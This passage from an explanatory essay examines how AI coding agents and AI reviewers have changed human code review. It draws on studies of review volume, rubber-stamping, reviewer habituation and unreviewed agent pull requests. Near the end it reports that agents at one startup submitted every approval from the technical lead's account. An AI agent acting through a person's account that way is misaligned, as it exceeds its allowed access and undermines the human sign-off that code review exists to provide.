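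If two reviewers each missed 38.7% of bugs independently, both would miss about 15% (0.387 × 0.387), so together they would catch 85%. The real gain was far smaller. The comparison is a little unfair to the pair, because the two models had to share the same $3 and the best single-model setup may already have used several runs. Even so, it suggests that different models miss many of the same bugs, just as the pairs of nurses missed many of the same errors in the simulated medication rounds.

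### What AI reviewers do better

An AI reviewer does not get tired or bored, so its hundredth review of the day can be as thorough as its first. It is also not under deadline pressure of its own or worried about offending a colleague. GitHub offers three levels of review, and its tests produced the following results.

| Level | Reviewers | Issues caught (estimate) | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
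| Lite | 4, with a vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, plus one that checks their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

These are GitHub's own estimates, and it tested Max only on reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. But few teams could get a person to review every change for about a dollar. The extra reviewer can also look at files outside the proposed change. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing. Another file, which a tired human reviewer might not have opened, showed that the app already handled this, so Copilot had a reason to drop the warning.

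The vote in Lite differs from maker-checker, which adds checkers so that any one of them can object. Any of the three people at Citibank could have stopped the payment, whereas Copilot publishes a comment in Lite only if enough reviewers flag the same issue. This reduces false alarms, but it can also discard a real bug that only one reviewer noticed.

AI reviewers can also read far more than people can. In August GitHub removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines per review, but Copilot still skips some files, including those that list the outside software a project depends on. A one-line change to such a list can bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the team has read, and GitHub does not explain how Copilot's approval treats a pull request that contains such a change. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November an "Adaptive" setting that gives routine changes only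 a quick pass. This saves money, but a fault in a change that looks routine may get less attention.

### Faster reviews and shorter replies

The largest study of how AI reviewers affect human review found gains in speed but not quality. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects. They compared each project before it used AI reviewers, while it used early AI reviewers that only commented on the code, and after it adopted agents that could explore the project and run tools.

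The projects fell into three groups based on how they had adopted AI review. In projects that adopted it gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code between the first period and the last. In those that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. Projects that had relied heavily on the early AI reviewers saw no significant change. Part of the reduction may come from measuring time per line, because agents tended to review larger changes, which spread any fixed delay over more lines.

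To judge quality, Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing descriptions. At least one sign was present in 69–76% of pull requests that only people reviewed, and the share was higher for most combinations of people and AI. The difference came mainly from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A team that runs one AI reviewer on everything will trigger this sign almost automatically. The result shows that many projects have come to depend on a single reviewer, so any blind spot that reviewer has will affect nearly all of their changes. The study did not measure whether more faults escaped review.

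More worryingly, when an agent reviewed first or several agents took part, the agents took over the inspection in 75–95% of pull requests. They posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change. This reviewer, like most of the nurses in the Sydney hospital, had seen someone else's answer first.

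How much an AI reviewer helps therefore depends partly on how people respond to it. The earlier team merges 300 changes a week, six of them faulty, and its hurried reviewers miss 30% of the faults. Suppose the team adds an AI reviewer that catches 61% of faults, as GitHub estimates for Balanced, and that people and the AI miss faults independently.

| Who reviews | Faults missed by people | Escaped defects per week |
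|---|---|---|
| People only | 30% | 1.8 |
| AI only | – | 2.3 |
| Both, with people as careful as before | 30% | 0.7 |
| Both, with people relying on the AI | 80% | 1.9 |

If people stay as careful as before, the AI reviewer cuts escaped defects by more than half. If they start to rely on it and miss 80% of faults themselves, the team is slightly worse off than without AI review. Shared blind spots would make combined review less effective than these figures suggest.

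## A software company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, mostly by having AI write the code, and human review changed a great deal over that period. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

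### How the researchers measured the gain

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output hardly changed when the order came out. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools, then kept rising as they used the tools more. By the end of this period, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests.

Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could measure how each person's output changed after starting and compare this with colleagues' output in the same months. Anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or the order itself, should cancel out. Adopters' output had been flat before they started, which suggests the comparison isn't picking up an existing upward trend. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by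 about 1.5 by April 2026. They are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size. Their simplest model gives an average gain of 42% from adoption, while two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Some of the extra lines may just be wordier code, but reviewers still had more and larger pull requests to review.

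The review figures are less rigorous than the output estimates. They are company-wide trends with no comparison group, and the researchers present them as a description of what happened.

### Where the extra changes went

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. If each reviewer had worked the same hours and divided them evenly, each pull request would have got about half as much time, and the search model in the section on patent examiners suggests that misses would have more than doubled. Instead, the company stopped having a person look at every change.

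The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84% and overtook human review within months of the order. The share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Subtracting these from the human-review shares leaves silent approvals, which have no written comment, at 50% of all pull requests before and 47% after. Silent approvals therefore rose from 56% (50 out of 89) to 69% (47 out of 68) of the pull requests that a person reviewed.

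The counts give a different impression from the shares, which make it look as if reviewers were doing less. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, which gives roughly the following counts.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
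| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The number of pull requests that reviewers commented on grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It seems that each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for reviewing with comments, and that the additional pull requests were approved without comment or got no human review.

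This fits the prediction that scrutiny of each change falls as volume rises. But if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems and the author has fixed them, a careful human reviewer may have nothing to add. The monthly medians also mix experienced reviewers with newcomers, so finding out whether the same people became less careful would take a study that follows individual reviewers.

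During 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to 66 hours or more for the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a commented human review, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company became faster overall because fewer changes went through this kind of review. Late in the period, it also began to let some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval.

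### Reverts and follow-up fixes stayed flat

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of merged pull requests. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. If the thinner review had let many more faults through, the share of reverts should have risen.

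He and colleagues also checked whether the developer of each merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same project within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written change than after other changes. But developers also opened new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were simply busier. After adjusting for this, the researchers found a difference of only 0.3 points, well within what chance could produce.

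One explanation is that the missing human reviews had caught few problems. Many review comments concern naming or style, and half of all pull requests had passed without a comment even before the order. The company may also have chosen low-risk changes for automatic approval, where reviews were least likely to find anything.

Another possible explanation is that the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. The timing fits, and GitHub's estimate that its own AI reviewers catch 57–67% of issues makes this plausible. But the company expanded AI review while it was cutting back human review, so we cannot tell from its records whether the AI reviewers were useful or human review had never helped much.

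More faults may also have got through without these measures detecting them. A revert requires someone to notice the fault and decide that undoing the change is better than patching it. Agents make patching easier, which would keep reverts low however many faults there were. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, which hints at this. The researchers estimate that fixes rose from about one in seven pull requests to one in five. Part of that rise may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, since the researchers sorted pull requests largely by title. Developers may also have used agents to clear old bugs. The researchers had no issue-tracker data, so they could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new.

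The test for follow-up fixes can't show whether the loss of human review let more faults through. It compares AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, and people reviewed both kinds about equally often. The test can help show whether AI-written code needs more repair, but it is too imprecise to detect small differences. Nearly half of all merged pull requests were followed by a bug fix from the same author within a week, and the published *p*-value of 0.78 implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. If a maker errs in 2% of changes, that rate could double without the test reliably detecting it.

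He and colleagues say their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out harm, because counts of reverts and quick fixes miss live incidents, defects that emerge slowly and code that is hard to maintain. The company's label for AI-written changes may also be skewed towards safer ones. They regard the company as close to a best case for output, because it had no cap on AI spending and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance.

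Since the measures stayed flat, the company's software probably did not start breaking in obvious ways soon after release. The measures are much weaker evidence against faults that are hard to notice, such as an invoice that is off by a cent.

### Longer reviews at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a much larger study, found nearly the opposite response. The two Harvard economists used records of code changes, calendars and issue-tracker tasks from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, much as He and colleagues compared developers.

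In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covered 718 firms, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, but the firms did not finish significantly more tasks. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers required revisions to a larger share of changes. In November the economists updated the paper with data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) gives these results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a commentary on the new version.

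| Outcome | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Two days before this commentary, Woodruff published an essay claiming that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp when output rises sharply. Woodruff withdrew the claim after reading the paper, and now thinks review works as a safeguard even under heavy load. On this view, pull requests rose 35.7% but finished tasks rose only 13.7% because reviewers caught poor work and sent it back.

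That is probably part of the gap, since reviewers did ask for more revisions. But the gap could also appear if developers used more pull requests for each task, if finished code sat waiting for a reviewer, or if agents wrote code that the firm had little need for. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that the gains shrank even more on the way to a finished product. AI tools raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

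If the figures for labour and pull requests are on the same basis, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 divided by 1.357). The 56% increase in time to approval must then be mostly waiting and going back and forth, with little more work on each change. Even so, the 655 firms seem to have added roughly enough effort to keep up their old level of attention, while the company with the doubling target did not.

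Yet neither study found a clear sign of worse quality. If the depth of human review strongly affected reverts or bug reports, the company that cut back human review should have done noticeably worse than firms that kept it up. Perhaps its AI reviewers made up the difference, or perhaps neither measure captures the faults that careful review prevents. The comparison is loose because the studies used different measures and the companies differ in many other ways. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor substitute for outage data.

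### What reviewers at Microsoft reported

Neither set of records shows what reviewers were thinking. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The developers worked at a large multinational company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. The researchers focused the interviews on people with heavy review loads. They sent the survey to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and asked how reviewing had changed since AI began to write code.

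| Change since AI began to write code | More, or agree | Less, or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Code that is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Authors who cannot explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
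| Descriptions that lack the context a reviewer needs | 20% | 47% |
| Effort spent verifying that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |

Pull request descriptions have improved, but authors are more often unable to explain what they submitted, presumably because an agent wrote both the code and the description. A reviewer may then find nobody who can explain why a change takes a certain approach. One interviewee had asked authors such questions and been told that the AI had done it that way and they had left it.

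More encouragingly, 56% now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem, as a checker should under maker-checker controls. Newman and colleagues add that reviewers may have to do this partly because the purpose of AI-written changes is often unclear.

Reviewers used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely, but now they often cannot tell how much of a change that colleague wrote or even read. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's work. People do not have time for that. Another interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", and a third said that authors in a rush want approval rather than a review.

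AI reviewers did not seem to relieve the pressure. People who had used AI for review, or had seen AI-generated comments on the changes they reviewed, did not report less difficulty keeping up, and neither did those who had done so more often. Those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

Overloaded people have the most reason to try AI review, so this pattern could appear even if it helped every one of them. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there was hardly anyone to compare the rest with. Among users, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Even so, their workload can get worse. If AI cuts a review from 30 minutes to 20 but the queue grows from 10 pull requests a week to 20, the reviewer spends 400 minutes a week on reviews instead of 300.

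The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Those who found reviewing a burden may have been more likely to reply. Still, the results suggest that longer reviews are not always more careful. Many of these developers were spending more effort on some aspects of review but felt they were doing a worse job overall.

### Slow queues first, shortcuts later

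The three studies conflict less than they appear to. When people at the company with the doubling target did review a change, they acted somewhat like the reviewers in Chen and Stratton's firms. At the company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments. The company stood out for how many changes got no human review.

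The amount of extra work probably explains much of this. A firm with 36% more pull requests can move some people from coding to review. A company with 210% more would have needed about three times as much reviewing to give each change the same attention, and three times as many people who knew the code well enough. In the November data, according to Woodruff, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Such people are scarce, and hiring does not quickly produce more of them.

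But volume cannot be the whole explanation. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures for more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, another seller of engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91% and bug counts rose by 9%. These teams had far more to review than Chen and Stratton's average firm and still spent a long time on reviews, so a large increase in volume does not always lead a company to skip them.

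The target probably mattered too. The company that ordered the doubling had told everyone that merged pull requests were the measure that mattered. Each hour a change waited for careful review lowered that number, much as careful checking had counted as delay at Wells Fargo. Chen and Stratton's firms had no common target of this kind. But He and colleagues had no similar company without a target for comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown.

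Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The company's delays first lengthened during 2025, then shortened as more changes bypassed human review. Assembled, a software firm, went through the same sequence. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that after Assembled adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, while the firm merged only slightly more than before. Assembled then built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk pull requests. A study that averages over many firms will mostly show slower reviews if most of them still have changes queuing for human review, and some of those firms may later let some changes bypass it too.

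Shortcuts can also make the remaining human reviews look more thorough than they are. Suppose a team has equal numbers of simple changes that take 10 minutes to review and difficult ones that take 50, so the average review takes 30 minutes. If the team lets the simple changes through automatically, the average human review rises to 50 minutes, although nobody is reading more carefully. This can explain only part of Chen and Stratton's result, because people still did most of the reviewing at the firms they studied, even though 79.1% of those firms had adopted AI review tools.

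Comment counts have a similar problem. In the Microsoft survey, 23% of those asked how they used AI for review said they had it generate comments and post them automatically, and 13% said they posted its comments by hand without editing. Researchers may count these comments as human review if they appear under a person's name. More comments per change would then be weaker evidence of careful reading. The decline in human comments at the company with the doubling target could also be larger than the fall from 39% to 21%.

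Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A manager who believes those figures and still has a long review queue has a strong reason to shorten it. Better tests and smaller changes would reduce the time to approval, but so would approving changes without reading them.

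## How reviewers of agent code changed over seven months

The company that doubled its pull requests recorded more silent approvals, but its monthly totals could not show whether the same people had become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 400 reviewers on public GitHub projects through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests in 2025. They found that these reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience. They think the best explanation is habituation, in which people who have approved many sound changes start to approve the next one by reflex.

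### More approvals and fewer comments

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) presents a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents up to 1 August 2025. Yu and colleagues used its subset of projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. They selected people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests and compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

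| Measure | What they compared | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | First and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review | First and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

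The two approval figures describe the same trend. Comparing halves uses a reviewer's whole record, while comparing the first and last tenths uses only the two ends, where the contrast is greatest. The first five tenths average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, almost the same as the halves. The 6.7-point rise between halves is therefore the better summary of how much a typical reviewer changed. Among all reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

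The approval rate was only 30%, even though the projects merged most of their agents' pull requests, because Yu and colleagues counted every approval, request for changes and comment-only response as a separate review, and one pull request can have several. In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews were only comments. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 68% of Copilot's pull requests in a subset of the same data were merged, and that its pull requests received an average of 4.94 reviews each.

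### The argument for habituation

Yu and colleagues' case rests on four claims:

1. Reviewers approve more of what agents submit as they gain experience.
2. The agents' changes did not become so much better or easier that this would explain the rise.
3. Reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone.
4. Reviewers now inspect each change less closely.

If all four are true, reviewers are probably approving changes they would once have questioned. The evidence for the first claim is good, but it gets weaker further down the list.

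### Fewer rounds or lower standards

Averaging each reviewer's approval rate gives nearly the same increase, from 30.5% to 36.6%, so the rise in approvals does not come from a few very active people. But the share of reviews that approve can rise even if reviewers approve the same pull requests. For example, if a reviewer comments twice before approving a pull request instead of three times, the share rises from one in four to one in three.

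Something like this may have happened with Copilot, which had the largest rise (9.1 points) and the only one clearly larger than chance would explain. Pinna and colleagues found that the share of Copilot's pull requests that merged stayed roughly level over the period, so reviewers may have been accepting its changes about as often as before, with less discussion. But new reviewers kept arriving, and their stricter habits could have hidden a rise in acceptance among experienced reviewers. Shorter discussions could also mean that reviewers were taking less care.

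### Better agents or better instructions

Yu and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that better code explains the rise in approval. The median size of agents' pull requests did not fall. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which would be a coincidence if one agent's improvement were the cause. In a separate model for each reviewer, approval rose with the number of reviews the person had done, and hardly at all with the date.

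None of this is strong evidence. Size is a poor measure of difficulty, and one change can be much better written than another of the same length. All of the agents received updates during 2025, so they could have improved together. The models have very little data for separating the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, because the two always increase together and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.

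If experience is the cause, it may have made people better at using agents rather than careless about reviewing their work. The data on Copilot cover only 11 weeks, starting in May 2025, when its coding agent was new. Many of the early reviews may come from people still learning what to ask it for. Someone who learns to describe tasks well will get better changes from the same agent and have less to say about them. The choice of reviewers could also exaggerate the trend, because people who found agents disappointing were less likely to reach ten reviews.

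Pinna and colleagues found that the share of Devin's pull requests that were merged rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, even though the agent was taking on more new features, which projects accept less often than most other work. This is some evidence that Devin's work improved, but a merge depends on the reviewer as well as the code, so the rise could also be due to reviewers' habituation.

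### Human-written changes as a comparison

Yu and colleagues found that reviewers in the same projects became less likely to approve human-written changes, which suggests that they had not simply become more lenient. In January 2025 reviewers approved human-written changes 37.8% of the time and agent-written changes 30.7% of the time. By June the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agent-written changes. It fell to 22.2% in July, but that figure comes from only 207 reviews.

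This makes general leniency unlikely, but the comparison uses monthly totals rather than following the same reviewers over time. Only 26 reviewers of agents' changes had enough data in both the early and late months for a direct comparison. The work may have changed too. If developers started giving their routine tasks to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would have been harder on average. Approval would then fall for people's changes and rise for agents' changes, even if no reviewer became more or less strict.

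### What fewer comments mean

Yu and colleagues rely most on the decline in comments. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more pull requests but inspect them as closely as before. These reviewers instead wrote 22% fewer comments, and those whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most.

Much of this decline could follow from the rise in approvals, because a reviewer who approves usually has less to object to. If approvals never came with comments on specific lines, the other reviews in the first tenth must have averaged 1.40 such comments to produce the overall average of 1.01. If that 1.40 had held, the higher share of approvals alone would have lowered the overall average to 0.81 by the last tenth, close to the actual 0.79. Some approvals do come with line comments, so the true effect is smaller, but it could still account for most of the decline.

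Reviewers also write fewer comments when there are fewer faults to point out, or when an AI reviewer has already mentioned them. People whose trust is justified can also inspect less closely than before. In the search model from the section on patent examiners, a well-calibrated checker spends less time checking as the maker improves, and eventually stops.

The longer wait is equally ambiguous, because it is counted from the opening of the pull request to the review and so includes nights, weekends and time in a queue. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading, but they did not measure queue length or reading time.

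### The data that would decide

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) provide a partial one in *Who Finishes the Job?*. In projects from the same dataset with at least 500 stars, they looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault introduced by a merged change. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' changes needed such a repair, compared with 2.3% of human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

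By June, reviewers were approving agents' changes more readily than people's, although the agents' changes more often needed repair. This is some evidence that reviewers trusted agents too much, but the figures include changes that nobody reviewed. Agents also make repairs easy, so teams may fix small faults in agents' code that they would have left in a colleague's. In 70% of cases, the agent that had written the faulty change also submitted the repair.

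Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not examine the reviewers' experience, so their results cannot show whether more faults got through as reviewers gained experience. Three kinds of data would help settle the question.

| What to measure | If reviewers became habituated | If their trust was justified |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in early and late changes before review, counted by experts who do not know the dates | About as many | Fewer |
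| Planted faults that the same reviewers catch early and late | Fewer | About as many, unless careful checking no longer pays |
| Merged changes that later need a repair | More | No more |

Repairs are the easiest to count, but counting them has two problems that planted faults avoid. First, the count can hide worse reviewing, because it stays the same if agents make half as many faults and reviewers miss twice as large a share of them. Second, a researcher would need about 3,500 merged changes from new reviewers and as many from experienced ones to distinguish a repair rate of 4.5% from one of 6%.

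### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search pictures for rare objects. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later researchers found this effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

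The effect makes checkers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but they can still miss fewer in total. Across 1,000 pictures, a 7% miss rate leaves 35 unfound if there are 500 targets, while a 30% miss rate leaves three unfound if there are ten. In the same way, a team whose agent makes far fewer faults will probably ship fewer of them even if its reviewers become less alert. The danger is greater if the team relies on its reviewers to catch as large a share of faults as before, for instance when it lets the agent work on its payment system.

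Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell rare targets from other objects about as well as they could common ones, but they needed more evidence before reporting a rare one. This shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, though the smallest studies found the largest shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after each picture whether they had been right, which with rare targets mostly meant telling them repeatedly that there was nothing to find.

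Inattention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to people's thoughts drifting from the search.

Some of this should apply to code. Reviewers decide when to stop looking at a pull request, as radiologists do with a mammogram, and those who expect to find nothing can stop too early. The share of merged changes that needed repair is also close to the share of pictures that contained a target in most of the experiments, which was 2–5%.

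But the effect may well be weaker in code review. Reviewers rarely learn right away whether an approval was correct, and the shift in the experiments was smaller without that feedback. In 2025 they also found plenty to comment on, so only the serious, hidden faults were rare.

Reading code also differs from searching a picture because the people in the experiments knew what they were looking for, and it was in plain view. A reviewer often has to work out what the code should do, or run it on a new example, before a fault becomes visible. A reviewer who skips that work has no evidence of a fault, however willing they are to report one.

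The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. The closest equivalent for a software team would be to plant faults regularly and tell reviewers which ones they missed.

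### Trusting a machine that usually works

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call a related problem automation complacency. People who supervise a reliable machine monitor it less, and are then slow to notice when it fails. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the routine work also deprives people of the practice they need to step in.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed the hidden fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at four or five out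 of five.

A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are very small, and some faults were much harder to find than others. Still, the pattern resembles what one person told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

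Other results from the experiment count against habituation. Participants who often gave agents long tasks caught about as many hidden faults as those who seldom did, so experience with agents had not obviously made them careless. Skill mattered more. Beginners in Python caught 17% of the faults, while advanced programmers caught 57%. Participants caught 28% in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

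Complacency probably applies to code review better than the low-prevalence effect does, because it concerns trust in a machine's work and does not depend on how a target looks. However, an operator has to notice a failure whenever it happens, while a reviewer has to make a decision about a finished change, which gives a team an obvious point at which to require a check. The participants in the experiment had also given the agent its task themselves, and an independent reviewer might have been more suspicious.

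Reviewers do not seem to develop this trust just from knowing that a machine wrote the code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports an experiment in which developers reviewed code with planted bugs. The code author's job title biased their ratings, but a label disclosing AI use did not. Reviewers may respond more to reputation, which an agent can build through months of sound changes.

### Pull requests that nobody reviewed

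These findings cover only people who did review something. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's more popular projects. Only other AI tools or agents reviewed a further 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

The first figure almost certainly overstates how much went unchecked. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. Their total of 39,122 comments also exactly matches the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. The dataset stores formal approvals and comments on specific lines separately, so they may have left those out. Most of the pull requests also came from a single agent, Codex, which wrote 21,799 of them (65%), according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*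 (2026).

The results were different in projects for which the researchers also had human-written pull requests. There, 28.9% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 34.5% of people's. Human reviewers took part about equally often, in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's, but what they wrote differed between the two groups.

| Comments by people | On agents' pull requests | On human-written pull requests |
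|---|---|---|
| Instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |
| Commands to other automated tools | 9% | 5% |
| Everything else | 66% | 94% |

The last row counts remarks such as "thanks" along with detailed criticism, so it overstates how much real reviewing took place. A reviewer may instruct an agent after reading the code carefully, for example by telling it to add a missing check. But a reviewer who directs the work for several rounds gradually becomes one of its makers. Even the count of human reviewers is becoming less reliable, because agents can act through people's accounts. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) found that agents at one startup had submitted all 86 approvals from the technical lead's account during the last weeks of the study.

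The AIDev data end in mid-2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. Some of the trust that reviewers showed too early may now be justified, and the remaining faults are probably rarer and harder to see. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,860 public projects up to February 2026 and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones.

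Agarwal and colleagues see the fall in the unreviewed share as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported. Both findings can be true, because people could review more changes but review each one less thoroughly. Still, the unreviewed share should not have fallen so far if people had generally stopped caring what agents submitted.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out which people discussed each merged pull request in the average project over the whole period.

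| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who used the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the only author, the person who requested the change can count as an independent reviewer. By that measure, 65.5% of agents' changes had independent review, compared with 48.0% of human-written changes. The figure for agents drops to 25.4% if the requester also counts as a maker, as the maker-checker rule suggests. Independent review became somewhat more common during the period, but most of the improvement in review overall came from requesters reviewing changes that had previously gone unreviewed.

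## Rationing human review at Amazon, Anthropic and Apache DataFusion

When a team has more code changes than its reviewers can read properly, it has to choose which ones a person reviews. Payments departments have long made the same choice about invoices. Most don't have time to check a $40 stationery bill as carefully as the invoice for a $400,000 machine, so they commonly set approval limits by amount. A supervisor might approve invoices up to $5,000 and a manager up to $50,000, while anything larger needs two signatures. Software may pay a routine invoice automatically if it matches both the purchase order and the delivery record, and send only the mismatches to a person. Someone later checks a sample of the automatic payments.

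The old FedLine software had one such limit, a dollar threshold below which a wire needed no second clerk. Regulators recommended setting it to zero, which makes sense for payments that a bank cannot take back.

The amount of a payment is a good guide to risk because it caps what the payer can lose and comes from the supplier's invoice, not the clerk. A clerk can still split a $12,000 purchase into three payments of $4,000 to stay under the $5,000 limit, so auditors look for clusters of payments just below a limit.

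### What a good risk rating is worth

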